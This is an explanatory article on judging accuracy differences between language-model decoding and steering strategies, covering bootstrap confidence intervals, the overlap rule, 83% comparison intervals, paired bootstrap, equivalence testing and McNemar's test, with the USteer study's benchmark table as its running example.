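# Comparing decoding strategies on small reasoning benchmarks: bootstrap confidence intervals and what their overlap shows

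## Accuracy scores, decoding strategies and bootstrap intervals

A decoding strategy is the rule that chooses each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a language model's output, based on the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. The rule applies at inference time, when the trained model is answering questions, so researchers can change it without retraining the model, and they often propose new ones. The usual evidence for a new strategy is its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers test the same model with the old and new strategies, and the new one scores a few percentage points higher.

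The statistical uncertainty in these scores is also about a few points. Many reasoning benchmarks have between a few hundred and roughly a thousand questions, and at those sizes a 95% confidence interval extends about three to six points either side of the score. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports such intervals for five methods, and within each benchmark all five intervals overlap one another. Interpreting the table requires knowing what the methods do to a model and where the numbers after the plus-or-minus signs come from.

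### Decoding strategies

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "decoding" for procedures that convert a model's output probabilities into a sequence of tokens. The simplest is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. The same model should then give the same answer to a question each time, but that answer may not be the most probable one overall, because a less probable first token can lead to a more probable sequence.

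Sampling picks the next token at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, with longer pieces for likelier tokens. Lowering the temperature makes the long pieces longer and the short ones shorter, while raising it makes the lengths more even. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed as nucleus sampling, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, typically 0.9 to 0.95.

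Contrastive decoding compares two sets of predictions and favours tokens to which the better set assigns more probability than the other. In *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), both sets come from a single model. A model computes its prediction through a stack of layers, and a provisional prediction can be read from an earlier layer. At each step, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one and subtracts its log probabilities from the final layer's. This promotes tokens that gained probability between the two layers. The idea is that factual knowledge tends to emerge in later layers. In the paper's example, "Seattle" is about equally plausible at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in later layers. The reported results for four sizes of the LLaMA model are typical of this literature. Scores rose by 1.0 to 4.0 points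 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, while changes on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.8.

Activation steering changes the model's computation before it produces a prediction. It adds a vector to the hidden state, the list of numbers that carries the computation from one layer to the next. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes the operation as h′ = h + αv, where h is the hidden state, v the steering direction and α the steering strength. Wang and colleagues classify steering separately from decoding because it changes the model's internal state and leaves the rule for choosing tokens alone. The mechanisms do differ, but both kinds of method change the output of a fixed model without retraining it, so the distinction doesn't matter for comparing accuracy scores, and "decoding strategy" can refer to both.

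### Why a score is an estimate

Suppose a model answers 134 of 229 questions correctly, or 58.5%. The count is exact, but the percentage is an uncertain measure of how well the model handles questions of this sort, because a different set of 229 questions would have produced a different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". The true score is the average over that population, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it.

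The estimate varies for two reasons. One draw of questions may happen to be easier than another, which is question noise. And the model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, which is generation noise. (The literature also uses the terms "data noise" and "prediction noise".) If x stands for a model's average score on a question over many attempts, and σ² for the variance of its attempts around that average, Miller's decomposition for n questions is

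Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

where Var(x) is the question noise and E[σ²], the average of σ² over questions, is the generation noise. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers shrinks only the generation noise. Adding questions shrinks both.

Greedy decoding removes generation noise in theory, but the job-search company Indeed notes in a July 2026 post on its engineering blog that differences in hardware, server batching and API behaviour can change a model's output even at temperature zero. Even if the answers are fixed, question noise remains. In an example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. If each question drawn has an even chance of being one that A can answer, A's count has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions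 from one draw to the next, so a lead of two questions is unremarkable.

People write, collect and filter benchmark questions rather than drawing them at random from an infinite population, which weakens this argument. For a curated test set, Indeed advises reading the interval more modestly, as a measure of how sensitive the score is to the particular items included. Wang also allows for cases where only the specific questions matter, such as a driving theory test with a published question list. A deterministic model's score on such a test would have no uncertainty, and 52 would simply be better than 50. Papers on decoding strategies rarely concern such cases. They offer methods for use on new questions, so question noise matters to their claims.

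### The standard error of a proportion

The standard error (SE) is the standard deviation that an estimate would have over repeated samples of the same size. For a score p on n questions, each marked simply right or wrong, the formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 134 correct out of 229, p is 0.585 and the standard error is √(0.585 × 0.415 / 229) = 0.033, or about 3.3 percentage points. With enough questions, the scores from repeated samples closely follow a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore p ± 1.96 × SE. The half-width, the number after the plus-or-minus sign, is about 6.4 points, so the interval runs from 52.1% to 64.9%. On a yes/no benchmark, where guessing earns 50%, the low end is only about 2 points better than guessing.

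When a model gives one answer per question, this formula covers question noise and generation noise combined. For mid-range scores, the half-width depends mainly on the number of questions, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and still 0.21 at 30% or 70%. At 50% accuracy, the half-width is 6.5 points with 229 questions and 2.7 points with 1,319. Halving an interval takes four times as many questions because n is under a square root.

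### What a 95% interval means

The 95% describes the procedure used to compute the interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers kept computing 95% intervals in valid applications, on average 95% of them would contain the true value. Indeed's post simulates this by fixing a model's true accuracy at 70%, generating results on 200 inputs and computing an interval, then repeating the process 2,000 times. With one answer per input, 96.0% of the intervals contained 70%.

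The true score is a fixed number, so a particular interval either contains it or does not. Saying that the true score has a 95% chance of lying between 52.1% and 64.9% is therefore a mistake, one that Greenland and colleagues list among the common errors. Assigning a probability to where the true score lies requires a prior distribution, meaning an assumption about which accuracies were plausible before the test. The calculation then produces a Bayesian credible interval rather than a confidence interval.

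The interval is also not a prediction of the next score. If a second team drew a fresh benchmark of the same size, its score would have about an 83% chance of falling inside the first team's interval under ideal conditions, because the second score has its own noise.

These errors are common among people with statistical training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made almost no difference. That figure may slightly understate their understanding, because one statement was the familiar phrase that "we can be 95% confident" the true mean lies between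 the limits, which some respondents may have read loosely. A later Spanish study also criticised the questionnaire on methodological grounds. Still, many readers of a table of overlapping intervals probably misunderstand even a single interval.

### The percentile bootstrap

The standard error formula requires knowing how the score varies from sample to sample. The bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced in *Bootstrap Methods*, estimates that variation by resampling the questions already answered. These stand in for the super-population, since nobody can draw new benchmarks from it. For a single accuracy score, the percentile version works as follows.

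1. Write down a 1 for each question the model answered correctly and a 0 for each it missed. In the example this gives 134 ones and 95 zeros.
2. Draw 229 entries at random from this list with replacement, putting each entry back before drawing the next. Some questions turn up two or three times, and on average about 37% do not turn up at all.
3. Compute the accuracy of this resample. It might hold 127 correct answers, or 55.5%.
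4. Repeat the drawing several thousand times. Indeed's simulation used 5,000 resamples for each interval.
5. Sort the resulting accuracies. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

A bootstrap over questions resamples the existing scores, so it requires no further model runs and very little computation. The same resampling can also produce an interval for the difference between two strategies.

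We can calculate the bootstrap interval for an accuracy score without resampling. Each draw has a probability of 134/229 of being a correct answer, so the number of correct answers in a resample follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 134 and a standard deviation of about 7.5. Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 119 and 149 correct answers, or 52.0% and 65.1%, which gives a half-width of 15 questions, or 6.55 percentage points.

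Liu and colleagues published exactly this half-width for this score. The gap between 6.55 and the formula's 6.4 comes from rounding. The formula gives a half-width of 14.6 questions, but a resample can only contain a whole number of correct answers. Liu and colleagues describe their method only as resampling examples from each evaluation set, but all of their half-widths correspond to a whole or half number of questions, as expected from percentile intervals.

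Sources differ on whether to use the bootstrap for a plain accuracy score. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The company Indeed accepts that the bootstrap and the formula agree on accuracy, but prefers the bootstrap because the same code handles other measures that have no convenient formula. The two methods nearly match in the USteer results. For standard decoding on the other three benchmarks, the formula gives half-widths of 2.80, 2.56 and 5.96 points, and the published bootstrap gives 2.78, 2.58 and 5.91. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that the percentile interval is too narrow in small samples. At these sizes, though, a reader can reconstruct the interval to within a fraction of a point from only the score and the number of questions.

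### The USteer study

Liu and colleagues, at Qualcomm AI Research and the University of California, Santa Barbara, published their study in September 2026. Their method, USteer, is a form of activation steering that aims to reduce hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) by shifting the model towards states of lower uncertainty.

At each decoding step, USteer applies the model's own output stage to the hidden state at one of the upper layers to get a provisional next token. It then computes a confidence score that measures how closely the hidden state aligns with the output stage's weight vector for that token. USteer moves the hidden state one step of length α along the gradient of this score, which is the direction in which a small change raises confidence fastest, and the computation continues to the next layer. The method requires no training. Confidence can be high even when the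 model is wrong, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that steering may then reinforce the mistake.

The experiments compared USteer with standard decoding, DoLa and two other steering methods, ITI and TruthX. ITI and TruthX both use trained classifiers to find a fixed "truthful" direction, then push the model in that direction at every step. ITI does this only in the attention heads, TruthX in all the internal representations. The main experiments used greedy decoding on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which have about one and three billion parameters. Worked examples in the prompt led the models to reason in writing before answering, and a response counted as correct if the final answer extracted from it matched the reference.

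The comparison used four benchmarks. CommonsenseQA (CSQA; 1,221 questions) tests everyday knowledge in multiple-choice form. StrategyQA (229 questions) contains yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Albany in Georgia will reach a hundred thousand inhabitants before Albany in New York. GSM8K (1,319 questions) requires a number as the answer, and AQuA (254 questions) consists of multiple-choice algebra problems.

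Liu and colleagues chose the steering strength α separately for each benchmark using a validation set, and their reported scores for CSQA, StrategyQA and AQuA also come from validation or development questions. If the tuning and scoring questions overlapped, USteer's results would look somewhat better than they should, and bootstrap intervals would not reveal this because they are computed by resampling the same scoring questions.

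The table below gives the results for the Llama model. Each cell shows the accuracy in percent with its 95% bootstrap half-width. The number in parentheses is the count of correct answers, which can be calculated from the accuracy and the benchmark's size.

| Method | CSQA (1,221) | StrategyQA (229) | GSM8K (1,319) | AQuA (254) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.94 ± 2.78 (622) | 58.52 ± 6.55 (134) | 34.19 ± 2.58 (451) | 37.80 ± 5.91 (96) |
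| DoLa | 51.19 ± 2.83 (625) | 60.70 ± 6.33 (139) | 36.39 ± 2.58 (480) | 31.50 ± 5.51 (80) |
| ITI | 54.46 ± 2.87 (665) | 59.39 ± 6.33 (136) | 35.56 ± 2.54 (469) | 37.80 ± 5.91 (96) |
| TruthX | 53.07 ± 2.78 (648) | 61.57 ± 6.33 (141) | 34.87 ± 2.58 (460) | 36.22 ± 5.91 (92) |
| USteer | 54.05 ± 2.78 (660) | 63.32 ± 6.11 (145) | 36.24 ± 2.58 (478) | 39.37 ± 5.91 (100) |

USteer's lead over standard decoding is largest in percentage points on StrategyQA, where 4.8 points amounts to 11 questions. On AQuA the lead is four questions. CSQA and GSM8K are larger benchmarks, so leads of 38 and 27 questions there are smaller in percentage points than the StrategyQA lead. CSQA is the only benchmark where the lead, 3.1 points, exceeds the half-width of either score's confidence interval, and even there the two intervals overlap from 51.3% to 53.7%.

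USteer scores higher than standard decoding on all four benchmarks, but ITI beats it by five questions on CSQA and DoLa beats it by two on GSM8K. On the Qwen model, USteer again beats standard decoding on all four, by 18 questions on CSQA, 5 on StrategyQA, 14 on GSM8K and 1 on AQuA, where ITI scores highest.

Liu and colleagues describe the intervals as wide relative to the differences among methods, "precluding conclusive claims of statistical significance under greedy decoding", and attribute this mainly to the size of the available benchmarks. They do claim significance for a separate set of repeated runs with sampling. They also point out that USteer scores higher than standard greedy decoding on every benchmark with both models, eight comparisons in all, and count this as complementary evidence that the method works.

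## The view that overlapping intervals leave a difference unproven

Liu and colleagues were cautious about their greedy-decoding results, and many readers apply similar caution as a general rule that if the 95% intervals of two strategies overlap, the results do not establish that one is better. Under this rule, no method in the USteer table can be called better than another on any benchmark. Some readers also take overlap as evidence that the strategies perform equally well, but that claim needs different evidence.

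### The case for the rule

The overlap rule needs very little information. Papers on decoding strategies usually publish scores, sometimes with half-widths, but not which questions each strategy got right. A reader with only the table can still check for overlap, and the check works the same way for accuracy and any other measure. Schenker and Gentleman (2001) criticize the practice in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, but grant that it is simple and convenient when a source presents lists or graphs of intervals.

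This view also leads to very few false claims. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, tested it for ecologists who compare species counts and population densities. They drew two samples from the same simulated population, computed an interval from each, and repeated this 10,000 times. In a typical case, the two 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time. Claiming a difference only when the intervals separated would therefore have been wrong about once in 200 attempts, compared with the one in 20 that the usual 5% test allows.

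This strictness is useful when a table compares many methods. Five methods make ten pairs on each benchmark, and one of those pairs may well look different by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so for ten pairs it lowers 5% to 0.5%. The overlap rule has almost exactly that error rate. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, similarly suggests informally lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% when a study makes many comparisons or when someone picks the pair after seeing the results.

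Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who develops statistical software for AI evaluation, gives another argument for caution. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo suggests that slight conservatism may be warranted because benchmarks are imperfect measures of the abilities they are meant to test. This argument is less convincing because adding questions doesn't reduce the error that arises when a benchmark measures the wrong skill or when researchers tuned a method on the scoring questions. With enough questions, the intervals will separate despite that error.

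### How far apart two scores must be

A significance test looks at the difference between two scores. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true scores were equal, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Suppose two strategies, A and B, each answer their own random draw of questions, so that their scores are independent. The standard error of the difference is then

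SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two independent scores have the same standard error (SE), the standard error of their difference is √2 × SE, or 1.41 SE. The difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 times that, or 2.77 SE. But the two 95% intervals separate only when the difference exceeds the sum of their half-widths, 1.96 SE + 1.96 SE = 3.92 SE. A difference between 2.77 and 3.92 SE is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

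The two thresholds differ because adding the half-widths allows for the worst case, in which one score is far too high and the other far too low. Independent errors rarely combine that way, so the uncertainty in the difference is smaller than the sum of the half-widths. When two intervals just touch, the difference is 3.92 / √2 = 2.77 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, well below 0.05.

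Standard decoding gave 134 correct answers on StrategyQA. Another strategy, tested on an independent draw of 229 questions, would need 155 correct answers for the difference to be significant, but 163 for the confidence intervals not to overlap. A reader using the overlap rule would therefore consider the difference unproven for any score from 155 to 162.

Cumming turned this geometry into a rule for reading graphs. Two independent 95% intervals can overlap by about 0.5 of a half-width and the difference will still be significant at the 5% level. The exact limit for equal standard errors is 0.59, so the rule is slightly strict. If the overlap is a full half-width, so that each score sits at the end of the other's interval, p is about 0.2. Cumming also checked the rule for proportions, which include accuracy scores, using samples of 2 to 100,000. An overlap of 0.5 of a half-width almost always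 gave a p-value between 0.025 and 0.05, provided the longer of the two overlapping half-widths was no more than about twice the shorter.

Strategies tested on the same benchmark have nearly equal half-widths, so they easily meet that condition, but they do not meet the condition of independence. Cumming warns that separate intervals cannot be used to assess the difference between correlated scores. Two strategies that answer the same questions usually have positively correlated scores, and this correlation lowers the threshold below 2.77 SE.

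Even so, a reader who has only a summary table can do better than check for overlap. If h_A and h_B are the published half-widths, the half-width of the interval for the difference between independent scores is √(h_A² + h_B²). Schenker and Gentleman conclude that analysts should not use overlap for formal testing unless they know its deficiencies and lack the information for a more appropriate procedure. When the scores are independent, the published half-widths supply that information. Overlap is convenient for a first look at a table, but that convenience doesn't justify skipping the calculation.

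The table below applies both thresholds to USteer's gains over standard decoding on the Llama model. All figures except the p-values are in percentage points, and the last three columns treat the scores as independent.

| Benchmark | USteer's gain | Gain at which the intervals separate | Gain needed for significance | 95% interval for the gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 3.1 | 5.6 | 3.9 | −0.8 to +7.0 | 0.12 |
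| StrategyQA | 4.8 | 12.7 | 9.0 | −4.2 to +13.8 | 0.29 |
| GSM8K | 2.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 | −1.6 to +5.7 | 0.27 |
| AQuA | 1.6 | 11.8 | 8.4 | −6.8 to +9.9 | 0.71 |

None of the four gains reaches even the lower threshold. The study contains 80 pairs of methods across both models and all four benchmarks. The pair closest to significance is DoLa and USteer on AQuA with the Llama model, where USteer answers 20 more questions correctly, a lead of 7.9 points. The intervals overlap by 0.62 of a half-width, just over Cumming's exact limit, and p is about 0.06. Because this pair is the most extreme of 80, it would need a much smaller p-value to be convincing. The overlap rule is too strict in general, but replacing it with the independent test doesn't change any verdict in this study.

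### When the intervals do not overlap

Separated intervals are much easier to interpret, because they imply a significant difference even when the scores are correlated. For two scores with correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference satisfies

SE(A − B)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B

A correlation cannot be lower than −1, so the right-hand side can be at most

SE_A² + SE_B² + 2 × SE_A × SE_B = (SE_A + SE_B)²

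The standard error of the difference, SE(A − B), never exceeds the sum of the two strategies' standard errors, SE_A + SE_B. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is greater than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), so it is also greater than 1.96 × SE(A − B) and is significant at the 5% level. This holds whether or not the two strategies answered the same questions.

Radean's *The Significance of Differences Interval* uses these formulas to show that the overlap rule and the proper test agree in every case only when ρ is exactly −1. Two decoding strategies would have this ρ only if one correctly answered exactly the questions the other got wrong. For real strategies running on the same model, ρ is far from −1.

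The guarantee covers only the noise that the intervals measure, and both intervals must measure the same kind. Researchers can run each strategy several times on fixed questions and compute intervals from the variation between runs. If those intervals do not overlap, the difference is larger than generation noise would explain, but it could still depend on which questions the benchmark contains.

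Separate 95% intervals also don't show that a difference is large enough to matter in practice, as Radean points out. Suppose two strategies score 60.0 ± 0.4 and 61.0 ± 0.4 on independent sets of questions. The intervals are separate, and the interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points. Someone who would adopt the second strategy only for a gain of at least one point still doesn't know whether the gain is that large.

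### Intervals drawn for comparison

If readers will judge by overlap, researchers can draw intervals that overlap only when the difference is not significant at the 5% level. For independent scores with equal standard errors, the two half-widths should add up to 2.77 SE, or 1.386 SE each. A normal distribution has 83.4% of its area within 1.386 standard deviations of its mean, which is why statisticians recommend 83% or 84% intervals for this purpose. A reader can convert a published 95% interval by multiplying its half-width by 0.71.

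Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003, *Journal of Insect Science*) worked through the algebra, ran simulations and made recommendations for cases where no standard test exists. MacGregor-Fors and Payton later checked whether the 84% rule also holds for asymmetric intervals. In their typical case, with no true difference, 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time, close to the 95% that a 5% test requires. They tried 48 populations, and 84% was the best level in almost all of them. They did not examine how often the method detects a real difference, but it must do so more often with 84% intervals than with 95% intervals, because the 84% intervals are narrower.

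In *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, Corotto calls the usual overlap rule a "myth" because it does not hold for any conventional type of error bar. He proposes plotting intervals designed for comparison, alongside or instead of conventional ones, and traces their mathematics to the statistician John Tukey.

The right level depends on the pair being compared. Radean gives the general multiplier, which replaces 1.96 in each interval:

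1.96 × SE(A − B) / (SE_A + SE_B)

This multiplier can take any value from 0 to 1.96. If the scores are independent but one standard error is twice the other, it is 1.46, which corresponds to an interval of about 86%. Positive correlation between the scores lowers it. In a table of five decoding strategies, the standard errors are nearly equal, but each of the ten pairs has its own correlation, so a single confidence level is unlikely to suit them all.

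Cumming makes the more practical objection that people will read these bars as ordinary 95% intervals. For example, *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, a study of dice experiments, labels the bars in its main figure "adjusted 95% confidence intervals", although with equal standard errors they are 83% intervals. A reader who took one as the plausible range for a single result would be using an interval that misses the true value about one time in six.

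Reporting the difference itself with a 95% interval avoids both problems. Readers can see whether the interval includes zero and how large the gain might be, and researchers who have question-level results can account for the correlation. Intervals for individual scores are still useful for judging how well each strategy performs.

### Bars that show one standard error

Arawjo reports that the error bars on AI companies' benchmark charts commonly extend one standard error either side of the score, often without a clear label. Such a bar is about half as long as a 95% interval and corresponds to roughly 68% confidence. In one chart, GPT-5.5's bar didn't overlap any other, which made the model look like a certain winner. When Arawjo lengthened the bars to 95% intervals, they overlapped.

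Anthropic labels the error bars on some recent results as computed by bootstrap sampling within problems, but doesn't specify whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals. Scale AI labels the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range". Arawjo found only one report that plotted 95% intervals, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

If the standard-error bars of two independent scores overlap, the difference between the scores is at most 1.41 times its own standard error, so it cannot be significant at the 5% level. A gap between the bars does not establish significance, since p is about 0.16 when bars with equal standard errors just touch. Cumming advises looking for a gap of at least one standard error before treating a difference as significant.

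The choice of error bar can change how a reader judges the CSQA results. The 95% intervals for standard decoding and USteer overlap by more than two points, but standard-error bars would leave a small gap, with standard decoding extending from 49.5% to 52.4% and USteer from 52.6% to 55.5%. A reader who mistook these bars for 95% intervals would conclude that p was below 0.01, when an independent-samples test gives 0.12.

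### An unproven difference and no difference

Overlap misleads most when readers treat it as evidence that two strategies are equally good. In *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, an editorial for the journal's authors and reviewers, Fisher (2026) lists among common misreadings the claim that a difference is not significant if two confidence intervals overlap. Fisher also warns against claiming "no effect" whenever a result misses the 5% threshold.

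These mistakes are common. Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in 22 health science journals that used or recommended the overlap method. In a survey that Radean cites, over 30% of published researchers in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine misinterpreted overlapping intervals. Radean also examined all the articles that two leading political science journals published in 2016. In 55% of them, intervals overlapped with no test or other information to show whether the estimates differed.

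One of Radean's examples concerns appeals in Israeli courts. The original study concluded that including an Arab judge on the panel made sentences more lenient for Arab defendants but had no effect for Jewish defendants. It reported this for both incarceration rates and prison terms, and in both graphs the intervals for the two groups overlapped. When Radean tested the differences directly, only one of the two analyses supported a difference between the groups, and a reader could not have told which from the overlap alone.

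For USteer on StrategyQA, the unpaired interval for the gain runs from about −4 to +14 points. The results are therefore compatible with a small loss, no change, or a gain that would be remarkable for a training-free method. A gain of five points fits the data better than no change does. On AQuA, standard decoding and ITI both answer 96 of the 254 questions correctly with the Llama model. The observed difference is zero, but its unpaired interval extends 8.4 points either side, so identical scores on a benchmark this small are weak evidence that two methods perform alike.

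Fisher would drop the threshold and have researchers report the size of an effect with its uncertainty, leaving readers to judge the strength of the evidence. This would be an improvement for StrategyQA, because readers learn much more from "a gain of 4.8 points, with an interval from −4 to +14" than from "the intervals overlap". But researchers sometimes want to claim that two strategies perform equally well, for instance when one needs less compute, and then they need a way to support that claim.

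Researchers can use equivalence testing to check whether two decoding strategies perform about equally well. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible, and then compute a confidence interval for the difference between the strategies. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can conclude that the strategies are equivalent to within that amount. With a margin of one point, an interval from −0.6 to +0.7 would qualify, but an interval from −0.6 to +1.4 would not. Statisticians often use a 90% interval because it corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. A 95% interval is stricter.

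Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the results, since otherwise they could pick one wide enough to contain the interval. The margin also has to be small enough that a difference within it wouldn't matter in practice. A margin of 15 points would make USteer and standard decoding "equivalent" on StrategyQA, but 15 points is too large a difference to ignore when choosing a decoding strategy.

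A difference can be both significant and negligible. If the interval runs from +0.2 to +0.8 points, the new strategy is better, but by less than a one-point margin. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the comparison shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Cumming notes that the psychologist Warren Tryon called this outcome statistical indeterminacy. All four of USteer's gains on the Llama model are indeterminate for any margin of a few points, at least when the scores are treated as independent.

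*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 95% bootstrap intervals for the change in accuracy when researchers steer a model's confidence during generation. In one setting with Qwen 3 32B, the interval was −0.8 to +0.4 points on GSM8K and −7.5 to +6.7 on AIME 2026, a much smaller set of competition mathematics problems. Both intervals include zero, so neither change is statistically significant, but they support different conclusions. If one point had been chosen in advance as the smallest difference that matters, the GSM8K result would establish that steering made no meaningful difference there. The AIME result leaves open a loss or gain of more than six points.

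Rao and Jaggi (2026) distinguish an unproven difference from equivalence in *BUDGETBENCH*, a study of memory strategies, which select or compress what a language model reads when its input is limited. They compared these strategies with giving the model the full text. One set of results showed almost no difference, and another favoured the full text. They describe the comparison as unresolved, adding that "no paired interval establishes equivalence".

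## The view that methods must be compared question by question

The intervals calculated above for USteer's gains treat the two scores as independent, although both strategies answered the same questions. Miller and Wang argue that researchers should therefore compute an interval for the paired difference, which is the difference between the two strategies' results on each question, averaged over the benchmark.

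Wang explains the idea with exams. Suppose student A scores 50% on this year's exam and student B scores 60% on last year's. B may have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the gap, so the same ten points are stronger evidence that B is better.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let Aᵢ be 1 if strategy A answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and define Bᵢ the same way for strategy B. The average of Aᵢ − Bᵢ over all questions equals the difference between the two accuracy scores, so pairing doesn't change the estimated gain. It changes only the uncertainty. The variance of Aᵢ − Bᵢ is its average squared distance from its mean, and multiplying out the square gives three terms:

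Var(A − B) = average of [(Aᵢ − Ā) − (Bᵢ − B̄)]² = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Ā and B̄ are the two strategies' accuracy scores on the benchmark. Cov(A, B) is positive when the strategies tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Dividing the variance of the per-question differences by the number of questions gives the squared standard error of Ā − B̄. This is the formula for correlated scores from the previous section, with ρ as the correlation between the two strategies' columns of ones and zeros.

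Two strategies tested on the same benchmark have nearly equal standard errors, so the standard error of their difference is approximately SE × √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their per-question scores. If ρ is 0, the difference must exceed 1.41 times the half-width of a 95% interval to be significant at the 5% level. This threshold falls to one half-width if ρ is 0.5 and to 0.63 of a half-width if ρ is 0.8. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is therefore far too strict for such data. If ρ is 0.5 and two 95% intervals just touch, the difference is 3.92 times its standard error, and p is about 0.0001.

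In Miller's decomposition, the covariance between two strategies' scores comes entirely from the questions. A question may be hard for both strategies, but the random variation in their answers to it is unrelated. Pairing therefore removes some of the question noise but none of the generation noise. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no additional model runs.

Miller understates the benefit of comparing models question by question. In an example where each model's average scores on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, Miller gives the reduction in variance as one third. The correct figure is one half, because each model's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

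Pairing is unlikely to widen the interval, since that would require a negative correlation. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, and two decoding strategies run on one model have much more in common. Wang's rule of thumb for pairs of models, based on measurements across many benchmarks, is that SE(A − B) is about equal to SE(A), which implies a correlation of about 0.5.

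### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap for a single score needs only a small change to produce an interval for the paired difference.

1. Make a table with one row per question and one column per strategy, and enter a 1 or a 0 for each result. StrategyQA would have 229 rows.
2. Draw 229 rows at random with replacement. Keep each row whole, so that whenever a question is redrawn, both strategies' results on it come along.
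3. Compute the two accuracies in this resample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this and read the 95% interval off the percentiles of the differences, as for a single score.

The second step is important because resampling the two columns separately could give one strategy an easy set of questions and the other a hard set. This would add noise that the real comparison didn't have, making the interval as wide as the unpaired one. For the same reason, nobody can reconstruct the paired interval from two separately published bootstrap intervals, such as those in the USteer table.

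The method also works when answers are not simply marked right or wrong. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 403 earth-science tasks and graded how well each agent used its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.193 higher than Qwen3.5-35B on a scale from 0 to 1. Resampling the tasks 2,000 times gave a 95% interval of 0.172 to 0.214 for the difference, which shows that the gap is real and large.

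### McNemar's test

When answers are either right or wrong, a comparison of two strategies depends on the discordant questions, those that only one strategy answers correctly. Liu and colleagues give an example, a multiple-choice question that asks why someone who wanted a kitten and a puppy got only the puppy. The model chose "kennel" without steering and the correct answer, "one choice for pet", with USteer.

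Let b be the number of discordant questions that the new strategy gets right, and c the number that the old one gets right. The gain in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Questions that both strategies get right, or both get wrong, matter only through the total n.

McNemar's test asks whether b and c are further apart than chance would explain. If the strategies are equally good, each discordant question is like a fair coin toss that favours one or the other. The approximate form of the test computes

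χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and calls the difference significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84, which is 1.96 squared. The exact form uses the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in b + c fair tosses.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an invented example. Out of 20 problems, a new method fixes 8 that the baseline got wrong and breaks 1 that it got right, and the two agree on the other 11. The test treats the nine disagreements as fair coin tosses, which would split 8 to 1 or more unevenly 20 times in 512, so the exact p-value is 0.039. The approximate form gives 0.020, which overstates the evidence because a bell curve fits nine coin tosses poorly.

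A common remedy is the continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it. In the example, this raises the approximate p-value to 0.046. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected form throughout. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it when there are at least 25 discordant cases and uses the exact test when there are fewer.

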